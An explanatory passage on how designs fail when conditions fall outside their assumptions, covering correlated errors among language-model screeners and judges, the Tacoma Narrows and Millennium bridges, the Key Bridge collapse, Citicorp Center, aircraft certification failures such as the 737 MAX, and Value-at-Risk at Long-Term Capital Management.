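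Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated 20 firms advertising the same job. Each firm used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.75^20, or 0.3%, if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of the applicants who got no interview were presumably unsuited to the job, so shared errors account for only part of the difference.

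Similar errors cause a more direct problem when one model grades another, because a grader that chooses the same wrong answer marks it correct. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key, and every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. The average correlation between similarity and score was 0.84, and some of the effect remained after accounting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model scored 51%.

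Both studies tested models that are now out of date, mostly on multiple-choice questions, so their figures may not hold for current models doing long tasks. If the tendency for more accurate models to share more mistakes has continued, newer models will have even more in common. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against questions with known answers, instead of assuming a judge from another company will catch the model's mistakes.

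## Structures and the loads their designers left out

The specification for Ariane 5's inertial units left out the rocket's trajectory. Structural engineers run a similar risk when they list the loads a bridge or tower must carry, because their margins may not cover a load they never listed.

### Tacoma Narrows and the steady wind

The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, opened in July 1940 and collapsed on 7 November. Its design allowed for winds of 120 mph (193 km/h), according to Structure magazine, but a wind of about 42 mph (68 km/h) destroyed it. The pressure of a steady wind rises with the square of its speed, so a steady wind at that speed would exert only about an eighth of the design force.

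The engineer Clark Eldridge proposed stiffening the deck with trusses 25 feet deep, at a cost of $11 million. Leon Moisseiff cut the cost to $6.4 million by using solid girders only 8 feet deep. He relied on deflection theory, in which the weight of a suspension bridge helps to hold it in shape, so the deck needs much less stiffness. He designed the girders to resist the sideways push of the wind.

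Deflection theory had already worked on large bridges, including the Manhattan Bridge in New York. Moisseiff took it further at Tacoma. The main span was 2,800 feet long, 350 times the depth of its girders, more than twice the ratio at the Golden Gate Bridge. It was also far lighter than the Golden Gate's span. His calculations covered the weight of traffic and the steady pressure of wind, but not the forces that arise when a moving deck changes the flow of air around it.

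Workers noticed the deck heaving while they were still building the bridge, which became known as Galloping Gertie. Observers once recorded waves of 48 inches in a wind of 3 to 4 miles per hour, yet on other days the deck stayed still in winds of up to 35. A load that simply grew with wind speed could not have produced that pattern. Burt Farquharson, a professor at the University of Washington, tested models in a wind tunnel and recommended curved shields to streamline the girders. The state's toll bridge authority approved the shields in early November, days before the collapse.

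On the Tacoma Narrows Bridge's last morning, the main span was rippling about 37 times a minute. Around 10 a.m. it suddenly began to twist instead, 14 times a minute, with its two halves tilting in opposite directions by up to about 45 degrees. An hour later a 600-foot section fell, and the rest of the main span soon followed.

### How flutter grows

For decades, physics textbooks explained the collapse as resonance, which occurs when a regular push matches the rhythm at which an object naturally swings. The usual candidate for the push was a train of vortices, swirls of air that break away alternately from the top and bottom of a blunt object. They do so at a rate of:

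f = S × U / D

U is the wind speed, D is the depth of the object, and S is a constant that depends on its shape, about 0.11 for this deck. A wind of 42 miles per hour is 61.6 feet per second, so an 8-foot girder would shed about 0.85 vortices a second, which published accounts round to 1. The deck was twisting only 0.23 times a second. For the shedding to match that rate, the wind would have had to drop to about 12 miles per hour.

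In *Resonance, Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure, and Undergraduate Physics Textbooks* (1991), Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan set out the error of attributing the collapse to resonance. They described the twisting as self-excited. In resonance, the push has its own rhythm and would continue if the bridge stood still. In torsional flutter, the engineers' term for this kind of twisting, the deck's own motion creates the push, so the two are always in time. Billah and Scanlan's view has been spreading gradually among physicists, according to Physics Today's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse*.

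The motion begins when the deck twists slightly, changing the angle at which the wind meets it. A vortex forms behind the blunt front edge and travels across the deck, shifting the pressure on it. Above a certain wind speed, that pressure tends to push the deck the way it is already turning. Each swing gains energy from the wind and loses some to friction in the structure. If it gains more than it loses, the next swing is larger and produces a larger push.

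A simplified equation taught by MIT OpenCourseWare describes the growth. If θ is the angle of twist, then:

θ″ + (b − a)θ′ + ω²θ = 0

Here b is the structure's own damping, which takes energy out of the motion, a is the effect of the wind, which depends on its speed, and ω sets the frequency of the twisting. The peaks of the solution change in proportion to e^(kt), where k = (a − b)/2. While a is smaller than b, k is negative and any twist dies away. Once the wind is strong enough for a to exceed b, the peaks grow exponentially. If each swing were 10% larger than the last, a twist of 1 degree would reach almost 7 degrees after 20 swings, which would take under 90 seconds at Tacoma's frequency. The change from dying away to growing is abrupt, and a calculation of steady wind pressure doesn't show the wind speed at which it happens.

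Scanlan (2002), in *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity*, blamed the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge on the deck's H-shaped cross-section, which readily produced a vortex at the front edge, and its low stiffness against twisting. Federal investigators had already measured in a wind tunnel how moving air changed the damping of a twisting model, but Scanlan suspected that too few people had read their 1941 report.

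Flutter explains why the twisting grew, but researchers still dispute how it started. Green and Unruh, in *Tacoma Bridge Failure*, point out that the bridge went from no twisting to very large twisting almost instantaneously, with little change in the wind. Exponential growth from a tiny twist should have taken longer. The mathematician Joseph McKenna objected that the standard theory explains small twisting motions, which nobody saw, but not the large vertical waves that turned into twisting. *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* (2015) quotes his objection and offers a model of the structure itself as an alternative. The twisting may have started when a cable fitting slipped, letting the two sides of the deck move separately, or when the vertical waves exceeded a certain energy and became unstable. Moisseiff's calculations included none of these mechanisms, so their flaw is much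 the same whichever explanation is right.

Engineers now measure the forces on a moving deck in wind tunnels and use them to calculate the wind speed at which flutter begins. Such calculations came within 10% of the measured response of a 1:100 model of Japan's Akashi-Kaikyo Bridge, then the longest suspension span in the world. But these tests have also been validated only within a limited range. Air flows differently around a small model in a slow tunnel than around a full-sized bridge. Engineers usually argue that this hardly matters for sharp-edged decks, which Scanlan called a "mostly unverified assumption". He also knew of no comparable collapse since 1940, which is good evidence that the method works for the bridges built so far.

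### The Millennium Bridge and its crowd

The London Millennium Bridge, a slender footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000. As crowds walked onto it, the deck swayed from side to side by up to 7 centimetres, and the bridge closed two days later.

The engineers of London's Millennium Bridge, the British firm Arup, had allowed for footsteps. People take about two steps a second, and design codes covered the downward push of each step. People also push slightly sideways, to the left with one foot and to the right with the other, so the sideways push repeats about once a second. The codes gave no figure for the sideways forces of a crowd on a moving deck. Strangers walk out of step, so it was natural to assume that their sideways pushes would mostly cancel.

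Researchers had described similar swaying on a crowded Japanese footbridge in 1993, but the codes did not yet reflect it. *Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* (Belykh, Jeter and Belykh, 2016) lists other bridges with the problem, including the Solférino footbridge in Paris and the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol.

Arup first tested people walking on moving platforms, then sent groups of walkers across the bridge. In one test on the north span, the engineers gradually added people, and the deck hardly moved until there were about 160 of them. Then the swaying grew quickly. Measurements showed that each person pushed, on average, in the direction the deck was moving, with a force of about 300 newtons for every metre per second of the deck's speed. Damping pushes against the motion, so the walkers were cancelling the damping, as the wind had done at Tacoma.

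The critical number of walkers follows from setting the two effects equal. A span with frequency f, damping ratio ζ and modal mass M (roughly, the mass that takes part in the swaying) has a damping of 4πζfM. Suppose N people spread evenly along it, each contributing a force of k times the local speed of the deck. Those near the ends move less than those in the middle, so together they cancel a damping of kN/2. The swaying starts to grow when N reaches:

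N = 8πζfM / k

If a span has a modal mass of 100 tonnes, sways once a second and has a damping ratio of 1%, the limit is about 84 people when k is 300. One more person adds little weight but can cause the swaying to build up instead of dying away.

The limit in this formula rises in proportion to the damping, so the bridge could be repaired by adding damping. At a damping ratio of 20%, the same span could take almost 1,700 people. Arup fitted the bridge with 37 viscous dampers, which work like the shock absorbers in a car, and more than 50 tuned mass dampers, which are weights on springs. The bridge reopened in February 2002 after a test with about 2,000 walkers.

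Why the walkers pushed with the deck is more controversial. In the best-known account, a slight sway leads some people to time their steps to the deck, which increases the sway and draws in more people. *Low Dimensional Description of Pedestrian-Induced Oscillation of the Millennium Bridge* (2008) describes this loop. Steven Strogatz and colleagues had already modelled it mathematically in *Crowd Synchrony on the Millennium Bridge* (2005), treating each walker as an oscillator whose preferred rhythm is pulled towards that of the moving deck. In their model, the swaying and the walking in step appear together once the number of walkers passes a critical level, with little of either below it.

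Igor Belykh and colleagues argued in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge Instability without Synchronisation* (2021) that the swaying can start without people walking in step, and that they fall into step because of it. People walking on a moving deck adjust each step to stay upright. When they are out of step, their ordinary sideways pushes cancel out, but these small adjustments add up on average because they are all responses to the same movement. Allan McRobie, an engineer at Cambridge, co-wrote both papers.

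The later account seems more convincing. Arup's formula requires only a force that grows with the deck's speed, whatever the walkers' timing, and observers had seen people drift in and out of step with the bridge's sway. The central span swayed about once every two seconds, far slower than anyone's walking rhythm. A designer who thought that walkers had to fall into step might approve a bridge merely because its rhythm was far from theirs. In either account, people responding to the motion made it worse, much as traders' reactions to losses made the losses worse at the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998.

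### Ships that outgrew the Key Bridge

The designers of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge considered ship collisions, although the highway code they followed did not mention them. When the bridge opened in 1977, its two main piers had fenders of crushable concrete and timber. Four dolphins, freestanding cylinders 28 feet across, stood nearby to deflect off-course ships.

In 1980 a 390-foot container ship, the Blue Nagoya, lost its steering and hit Pier 17. The fender stopped the ship but was destroyed, and the pier suffered only minor damage. Workers rebuilt the fender to its original design. At the time this was good evidence that the protection worked, though only against a ship of that size.

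On 26 March 2024 the 984-foot Dali hit the same pier. It displaced about ten times as much as the Blue Nagoya, so at the same speed it would have struck with about ten times the energy. The NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) traces the accident to a badly fitted label that kept a wire from going fully into its connector. When the wire came loose, the ship lost power to its steering and its engine's cooling pump, and the engine shut down automatically. The Dali passed the dolphins without touching them. Police had stopped traffic in time, but nobody warned the crew repairing the road, and six of them died.

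Engineers already had a way to calculate this risk. In 1980 a freighter had brought down part of the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida, killing 35 people. That led the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) to publish a method in 1991 for estimating how often ships will bring down a given bridge. For each pier and each type of ship, the yearly frequency of collapse is:

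AF = N × PA × PG × PC × PF

N is the number of ships a year, PA the probability that a ship goes off course, PG the probability that it then hits the pier, and PC the probability that the bridge collapses as a result. PF adjusts for anything that shields the pier. The total for the bridge is the sum over all piers and ships.

NTSB's *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025) applied this method to the Key Bridge with recent traffic and calculated a collapse risk of 0.0029 a year, or about 1 in 340. That is almost 30 times AASHTO's limit of 1 in 10,000 for a bridge of its importance. Large ships made 3,775 passages under the bridge in 2023, so this works out at roughly one collapse for every 1.3 million passages, which would have been hard to notice from day to day. Over 30 years, the risk adds up to more than 8%, against 0.3% at AASHTO's limit.

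The NTSB made this calculation after the collapse, when it knew which hazard to look for, and one collapse cannot confirm a figure of 1 in 340. But the Maryland Transportation Authority, which owned the bridge, could have made it years earlier. AASHTO recommended the calculation for older bridges, though federal law did not require it. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, replied that the bridge had passed every federal safety assessment for 30 years, according to FreightWaves' *NTSB faults Maryland in Key Bridge collapse*. That is compatible with the NTSB's finding. In May 2023 inspectors rated the pier protection as in place and functioning properly. They had checked its condition, but not whether a fender in good condition could stop the ships that now used the port.

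In its final findings, the NTSB named the loose wire as the probable cause of the collision and the lack of protection as a contributing cause of the collapse and the deaths. It also concluded that the authority could have acted if it had assessed the risk. Replacing the bridge will cost an estimated $4.3 to $5.2 billion. Eight large new dolphins at the Delaware Memorial Bridge cost about $90 to $100 million, though the NTSB cautions that one bridge's costs can't be applied directly to another.

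The NTSB also asked the owners of 68 other bridges to calculate their risk. All of them predate the method or came too early for designers to have used it, and large ships pass under all of them. By 25 November 2025 the owners had reported these results, which NTSB's *Summary of Bridge Owner Responses* lists without having checked the calculations:

| Result | Bridges |
|---|---|
| Over AASHTO's limit | 14 |
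| Under the limit | 22 |
| Still calculating | 32 |

Both spans of Maryland's Bay Bridge, which has the same owner as the Key Bridge, exceeded the threshold for risk of collapse. Michigan's Mackinac Bridge had not yet been assessed, but its consultants have since found it below the threshold, according to the Mining Journal's *Report confirms Mackinac Bridge below threshold risk of collapse* (2026).

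These results will also go out of date if ships keep growing. Schuler (2026) reports in *Coast Guard Key Bridge Inquiry Finds U.S. Ports Facing Growing Risks* that the US Coast Guard requires a review of critical waterways at least every five years, but that 18 of the 41 port zones it surveyed had no record of completing one since 2015. The programme responsible for the reviews lacks almost a third of its staff.

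### Citicorp Center and the diagonal winds

Engineers retell famous failures so often that a mistake can become part of the story, such as the claim that resonance destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. The story of Citicorp Center may contain one too. The 59-storey Manhattan tower stands on columns at the middle of its sides instead of its corners because a church occupied one corner of the site. In 1978 a student telephoned its chief structural engineer, William LeMessurier, to ask about winds that strike a corner and push on two faces at once. According to Engineers Ireland, LeMessurier answered that the city's building code required engineers to consider only winds that hit a face head-on.

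The question led LeMessurier to recheck the tower's wind-tunnel results. In Joe Morgenstern's 1995 *New Yorker* account, diagonal winds raised the load on some braces by 40%, and the builders had bolted the joints instead of welding them as LeMessurier had specified. LeMessurier estimated that if a power cut disabled the tower's damper, a storm strong enough to bring the building down would come about once in 16 years. Welders strengthened the joints secretly at night. Hurricane Ella approached New York before they had finished, then turned away.

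Engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have since questioned the central claim. In *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section*, Park, Duthinh and colleagues analysed a similar tower supported by columns at the middle of each side. They used wind-tunnel data and a computer method that tracks the loads from moment to moment, so they did not have to guess how loads in different directions combine. They found that diagonal winds put 20 to 30% less force on the columns than head-on winds. In *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads*, Duthinh (2020) concluded that the load combinations feared in 1978 are too rare to matter for practical design.

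If that is right, the code had not left out the governing load, and Citicorp does not belong with Tacoma Narrows. But the researchers warned that their analysis ignores neighbouring buildings and the tower's exact shape, including its sloping top. Because it covers only loads, it also leaves open whether the bolted joints were strong enough for head-on winds. LeMessurier had results from tests of his own building but only rough ways to combine them. Even if diagonal winds were never the real danger, strengthening the joints was sensible given what he knew in 1978.

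## Aircraft flown beyond their certification assumptions

Aircraft designers also work from a list of conditions, but regulators write much of it. Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer must get it certified by showing an authority such as the FAA or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that it flies safely within a stated envelope of speeds, altitudes, loads and weather. This envelope is in effect the aircraft's design basis.

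### One in a billion

Other rules cover failures of the aircraft's own systems. The worse the effect of a failure, the rarer it has to be:

| Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor (slightly more work for the crew) | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major (much more work for the crew, possible injuries) | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous (serious or fatal injuries to a few people) | 1 in 10 million |
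| Catastrophic (usually the loss of the aircraft) | 1 in a billion |

The strictest figure came from a rough calculation. Regulators began with a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. System failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. The regulators then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it, a number they admitted was arbitrary, and divided the rate equally among them, which allowed each failure once per billion hours. No manufacturer can fly that long to check the result, so it calculates the probability from the failure rates of the parts. The rules also prohibit designs in which a single fault could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is.

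Even when this arithmetic is correct, the aircraft can be unsafe, either because it encounters conditions outside the envelope or because the analysts underestimated how bad a failure would be.

### Roselawn and the 50-micron limit

On 31 October 1994, American Eagle Flight 4184, a French-built ATR 72 turboprop carrying 68 people, was circling near Roselawn, Indiana, waiting to land at Chicago. Its de-icing system was running. As the plane descended, its ailerons, the hinged surfaces that make it roll, suddenly swung without a command from the pilots. The plane rolled upside down and dived into a field, killing everyone on board.

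Water droplets in a cloud can stay liquid below freezing and turn to ice when they hit a wing. The American icing rules, known as Appendix C, described such clouds by temperature, water content and average droplet size, up to 50 microns (0.05 millimetres). According to NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996), the droplets near Roselawn measured about 40 to 400 microns. A 400-micron droplet has 512 times the volume of a 50-micron one. Air flowing around the front of a wing carries small droplets with it, but a large droplet tends to keep going straight and can land farther back.

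The ATR 72 had inflatable rubber boots along the front of its wings to crack ice off. They covered about the first 7% of the upper surface, measured front to back. After the Flight 4184 accident, the manufacturer flew an ATR 72 behind an Air Force tanker that sprayed large droplets. The boots cleared the ice that formed on them but left a jagged ridge just behind, about 8 or 9% of the way back. Further tests with artificial ridges reproduced the start of the accident. The ridge disturbed the airflow over an aileron, and the change in pressure pulled the aileron out of position. On Flight 4184, this began when the wing met the air at an angle of about 5 degrees. The stall-protection system was set to warn the crew at 11.2 degrees, so it gave no warning.

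Appendix C was meant to include 99% of icing encounters, according to the FAA's review of the accident, *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212*. An aircraft that encounters icing on 50 flights a year would therefore meet conditions outside Appendix C about once every two years. This standard is much weaker than one in a billion. Regulators accepted it because they thought aircraft certified for Appendix C had enough margin for any icing, and most large airliners did. The FAA also found that flight crews wrongly believed an aircraft certified for icing could fly safely in all icing conditions.

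The manufacturer, ATR, had also not tested the aircraft in the full range of icing conditions for which regulators had certified it. It showed that the aircraft could circle for 45 minutes in 22-micron droplets, which are near the middle of the certified range of droplet sizes. Its flights in natural ice collected no data close to the freezing point, where NASA later found that ice can form farther back on the wing.

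The NTSB found 24 earlier roll-control incidents, all on the ATR 42, a shorter aircraft of almost the same design. Thirteen involved ice, and five of those happened in weather consistent with freezing drizzle or freezing rain. The first of the five was at Mosinee, Wisconsin, in December 1988, when an aircraft banked to 80 degrees before the crew recovered. ATR's analysis suggested that ice behind the boots had probably changed the forces on the ailerons. The company told airlines the next month that neither the aircraft nor the procedures needed to change. It later fitted small vanes to smooth the airflow and sent out a brochure about freezing rain. In March 1994, after the fifth incident and seven months before the Roselawn crash, it wrote that the change in drag was "incompatible with the most severe assumptions envisioned by the certification regulations".

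The FAA argued that nobody could have foreseen the accident, because the earlier incidents began with a stall and showed no unusual forces on the control wheel. The incidents did differ from the accident. At Mosinee, for example, the ailerons moved at 11.5 degrees, more than twice the angle at Roselawn. But the incidents had shown ice forming where the boots could not remove it, and ATR had already connected this with the ailerons. That seems enough to have justified a test in large droplets, even if it couldn't have predicted the exact failure. The NTSB also found that the accident might not have happened if the FAA had acted more positively on icing recommendations from 1981. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, put more of the blame on the crew, who had been distracted and had circled with the flaps partly extended.

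The aircraft was fixed fairly quickly. In December 1994 the FAA banned ATRs from flying in known or forecast icing, then allowed it again the next month with restrictions. ATR designed larger de-icing boots, and no ice formed behind them when the company repeated the tanker tests in droplets like those at Roselawn.

Changing the envelope took more than 20 years. Its original limits came from American research in the 1940s, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The FAA asked an advisory committee for a new rule in November 1997, received its proposals about eight years later, and put the rule into effect in January 2015. The new Appendix O describes clouds of large droplets. A manufacturer must show either that its aircraft can fly safely in all or part of these conditions, or that the crew can detect them and leave them safely. The rule covers aircraft under 60,000 pounds (27 tonnes),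 and heavier ones if air pressure on the control surfaces can move the pilot's controls.

The FAA allows the option to escape because it concluded that some types of aircraft cannot carry enough protection for the worst icing. This is sensible, but it makes the assurance depend on the pilots recognising the danger in time.

### Air France 447 and the ice crystals

An airliner calculates its speed by comparing the pressure of the surrounding air with the pressure of the oncoming air, which it measures with small forward-facing tubes called pitot probes. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked all three of Air France Flight 447's probes at about the same time as it crossed the Atlantic at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board.

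The probes had met their icing standard. According to FlightGlobal, the standard covered intermittent cloud up to 30,000 feet at temperatures down to −40°C, and the BEA found it "not representative" of conditions at high altitude. The bureau added that scientists knew little about the size of the ice crystals in such clouds, which made their effect on a probe hard to assess. A stricter regulator therefore could not have just looked up the right numbers. All three probes were the same type and flew through the same cloud, so having three helped no more than having three hydraulic systems had on United 232.

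Without a reliable speed reading, the autopilot switched off and the flight computers stopped protecting against a stall. The blockage lasted about a minute at most. But AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. One of them raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, and it fell into the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot switched off, killing everyone on board.

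A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the measured speed had dropped below 60 knots and the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. The designers had presumably not expected an airliner in flight to be that slow. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning came back, and it stopped again when he wrongly raised the nose. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) treats this behaviour of the warning as one possible reason why the crew never recognised the stall.

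Jean-Paul Troadec, the bureau's director, said that the accident began with the blocked probes but resulted mainly from the crew losing awareness of their situation, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Crews on other flights had lost their speed readings and recovered, which supports his view. But authorities already knew that these probes could ice up and, instead of making airlines replace them, relied on pilots to cope with a rare and confusing failure that these two pilots had not trained for.

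In August 2009 EASA required A330s and A340s with pitot probes made by Thales to carry at least two made by Goodrich. This reduced the risk that a weakness in one design would disable all three probes. EASA also updated its standards for pitot probes and proposed new icing rules.

### The 737 MAX and the pilots Boeing expected

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs. The two crashes killed 346 people in total, and neither involved unusual weather.

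The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which tended to push the nose up at steep angles. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS took its angle reading from one sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

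Boeing had considered false activation, and assumed that pilots would recognise it as runaway trim, a familiar problem in which the tail moves without a command, and counter it within seconds. The magazine FLYING reports that Boeing left MCAS out of pilot training for this reason. Because of the same assumption, Boeing rated a false activation in normal flight as major, a category with a limit of 1 in 100,000 flight hours. A catastrophic rating would have made the limit 10,000 times stricter and ruled out a design in which a single sensor could cause the fault.

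The chance of a crash is the chance of a false activation times the chance that the crew fails to stop it. If the fault occurred once in 100,000 hours, Boeing needed crews to fail no more than once in 10,000 such faults to keep the chance of a crash within one in a billion per hour. Three crews are known to have faced the fault. One flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before its crash, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely after switching off the motor that moves the tail. The other two crashed. If each crew had a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing, the chance that at least two of the three would fail is about 1 in 33 million.

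The simulator tests behind Boeing's assumption left out most of what made the fault confusing. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing moved the simulated tail as MCAS would but did not simulate the false sensor reading. In service, that reading also triggered a stall warning, which shook the control column, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said the assumptions about pilots that Boeing and the FAA used to certify the aircraft did not match how these crews responded to several alarms at once.

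Boeing had some evidence of the danger. In 2012 one of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. One slow response can't establish a failure rate, but it did show that the hazard rating depended on pilots reacting within a few seconds, and that a small delay could make the failure catastrophic.

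MCAS also became more powerful during development. The first version could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but still rated a false activation in normal flight as "major". MCAS could start again five seconds after a pilot had corrected it. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times before he handed over control. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor that moved the tail, as Boeing had told pilots to do after the first crash, but the aircraft was already flying so fast that they could not turn the tail back by hand.

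Boeing's safety assessment had to hold for the pilots who would actually fly the MAX, even if, as some people in the industry argued, better-trained pilots would have saved both aircraft. Boeing had sold the MAX as needing little new training. The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, including that manufacturers consider every alert a failure could trigger and how the combination would affect the crew. Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once each time the angle rises, and never overpower the pilots.

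### The A320 recall of 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose suddenly dropped. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 of the 124 people on board had minor injuries, according to the NTSB record on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent research site. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* adds that the movement lasted four or five seconds and probably occurred as one flight-control computer took over from another.

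A month later, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in these computers if they ran a recent version of the software. EASA warned that, in the worst case, the tail controls could move violently enough to exceed the aircraft's structural strength. It ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, and most airlines went back to the previous software version. The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service. Within days, fewer than 100 still needed the work, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

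Scientists doubted the solar explanation. SIDC, a Belgian space-weather centre, found no burst of solar protons in late October. Slashdot's *Was the Airbus A320 Recall Caused By Cosmic Rays?* reports that Clive Dyer, a radiation expert at the University of Surrey, called solar radiation that day unremarkable and suspected a cosmic ray from outside the solar system. Either kind of particle can flip a bit in a chip, turning a 0 into a 1. The source affects the risk estimate because cosmic rays strike aircraft constantly, while solar storms are intermittent.

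Investigators have not confirmed either explanation. The NTSB's preliminary report, dated 29 January 2026 according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, names the software design as a possible contributing factor and does not mention radiation. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued that July, uses equally cautious wording about a computer malfunction.

A software update can make hardware more vulnerable by removing or bypassing a check. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains that aircraft usually have several channels that make the same calculation and outvote one that is wrong, and that the software keeps three copies of critical data so that it can repair a damaged one. Daniels, a safety engineer who worked on the A380's landing gear, suspects that the update added a function that the other channels did not check,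 though he calls this a guess. Because the upset followed so soon after the update, he also infers that flipped bits are fairly common and that most aircraft systems tolerate them. If he is right, the earlier software protected against an ordinary hazard, and the update removed part of that protection.

In the A320 case, regulators acted after one incident with minor injuries, before anyone had established the cause. Five ATR incidents over more than five years had led to a much weaker response. Acting was somewhat easier in the A320 case, because airlines could return to older software that already worked, whereas ATR had to design and test new boots. Still, TEPCO failed to adopt this kind of interim protection while it waited for better evidence about tsunamis.

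### Forty million flights a year

These cases belong to an industry that has become far safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated the worldwide risk of death for airline passengers over half a century:

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The last period includes both MAX crashes. In 2024, the International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights, or one in 5.8 million. In June 2025, one Air India crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board. Figures for a single year are noisy, but the long-term trend is far too large to be due to chance.

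So an imperfect certification envelope is compatible with an excellent safety record, provided that aircraft rarely exceed it, most have enough margin to survive when they do, and people learn from the cases that go wrong. Aviation is unusually well placed to learn because airliners make as many flights in two minutes as the Space Shuttle made in 30 years, and they carry recorders that help investigators reconstruct what happened.

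A new design starts without most of that experience. When regulators grounded the MAX, it had been in service for 22 months and fewer than 400 had been delivered. Even if every one had flown 10 hours a day from the start, the fleet would have flown about 2.6 million hours. Two crashes in that many hours is a rate of at least one per 1.3 million hours, more than 700 times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

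## Long-Term Capital Management

Like the 737 MAX, Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a Connecticut hedge fund, had only a short record when it failed. It had traded for four and a half years when it lost about 90% of its capital in two months. Hedge funds are lightly regulated private funds for institutions and wealthy investors, and many trade with borrowed money. LTCM's partners included the bond trader John Meriwether and the economists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1997. The partners measured the fund's risk carefully and deliberately assumed it was higher than their data suggested.

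### Value-at-Risk

Value-at-Risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. Glasserman (1999) quotes the version used by the bank Chase, which had a period of one trading day and a probability of 1 in 100. Chase relied on VaR for everyday conditions and used stress tests, which calculate the loss from a chosen disaster, for abnormal ones.

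Suppose a bank holds two bond portfolios. Over the last 500 trading days, the daily profit or loss on each had a standard deviation of $1 million, and the correlation between them was 0.1. In millions of dollars, the standard deviation of the total is:

σ = √(1² + 1² + 2 × 0.1 × 1 × 1) = 1.48

VaR = 2.33 × 1.48 = 3.5

The bank should therefore lose more than $3.5 million on about one trading day in 100.

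This figure depends on three assumptions. First, daily results must follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of zero, in which 1% of days fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average. Second, tomorrow must resemble the last 500 days, or the standard deviations and the correlation won't describe it. Third, the bank must be able to sell or hedge its bonds at market prices within a day. Stulz (2008) points out in *Risk Management Failures* that a one-day loss is the right measure only under this condition. Otherwise the bank may go on losing money for weeks.

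Linsmeier and Pearson (1996) describe two other methods in *Risk Measurement*. Historical simulation estimates losses directly from past days instead of assuming a bell curve, while Monte Carlo simulation uses thousands of hypothetical days. Neither method is much use for estimating losses on a kind of day that is missing from both a bank's records and its assumptions.

VaR also doesn't show how much a firm could lose on the one day in 100 when its loss exceeds VaR. In Stulz's example, a firm with a one-day VaR of $100 million exceeds it only once in 100 days, but loses $10 billion that day. The firm's risk management would look excellent on every statistical test that counts how often losses exceed VaR.

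### Two bonds that should be worth the same

LTCM mostly looked for pairs of very similar assets at slightly different prices. It bought the cheaper one and sold the more expensive one short, meaning it borrowed that asset, sold it and bought it back later. If the prices converged, LTCM made money whether the market rose or fell.

The simplest pairs were US Treasury bonds. Investors pay a little extra for the newest 30-year bond because it is easy to sell, so its yield is slightly lower. In the 1990s, the gap between its yield and that of the previous 30-year bond was seldom much more than 0.1 percentage points, according to *Arbitrage*, a chapter by the sociologist MacKenzie based partly on interviews with LTCM's partners and other traders. The gap should close once a newer bond is issued.

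Suppose a fund buys $1 billion of the older bond and sells $1 billion of the newer one short when the gap is 0.1 percentage points. At yields of about 6%, a change of 0.1 percentage points moves the price of a 30-year bond by about 1.4%, so the fund makes $14 million if the gap closes. If all interest rates rise, its loss on the older bond is roughly canceled by its gain on the newer one.

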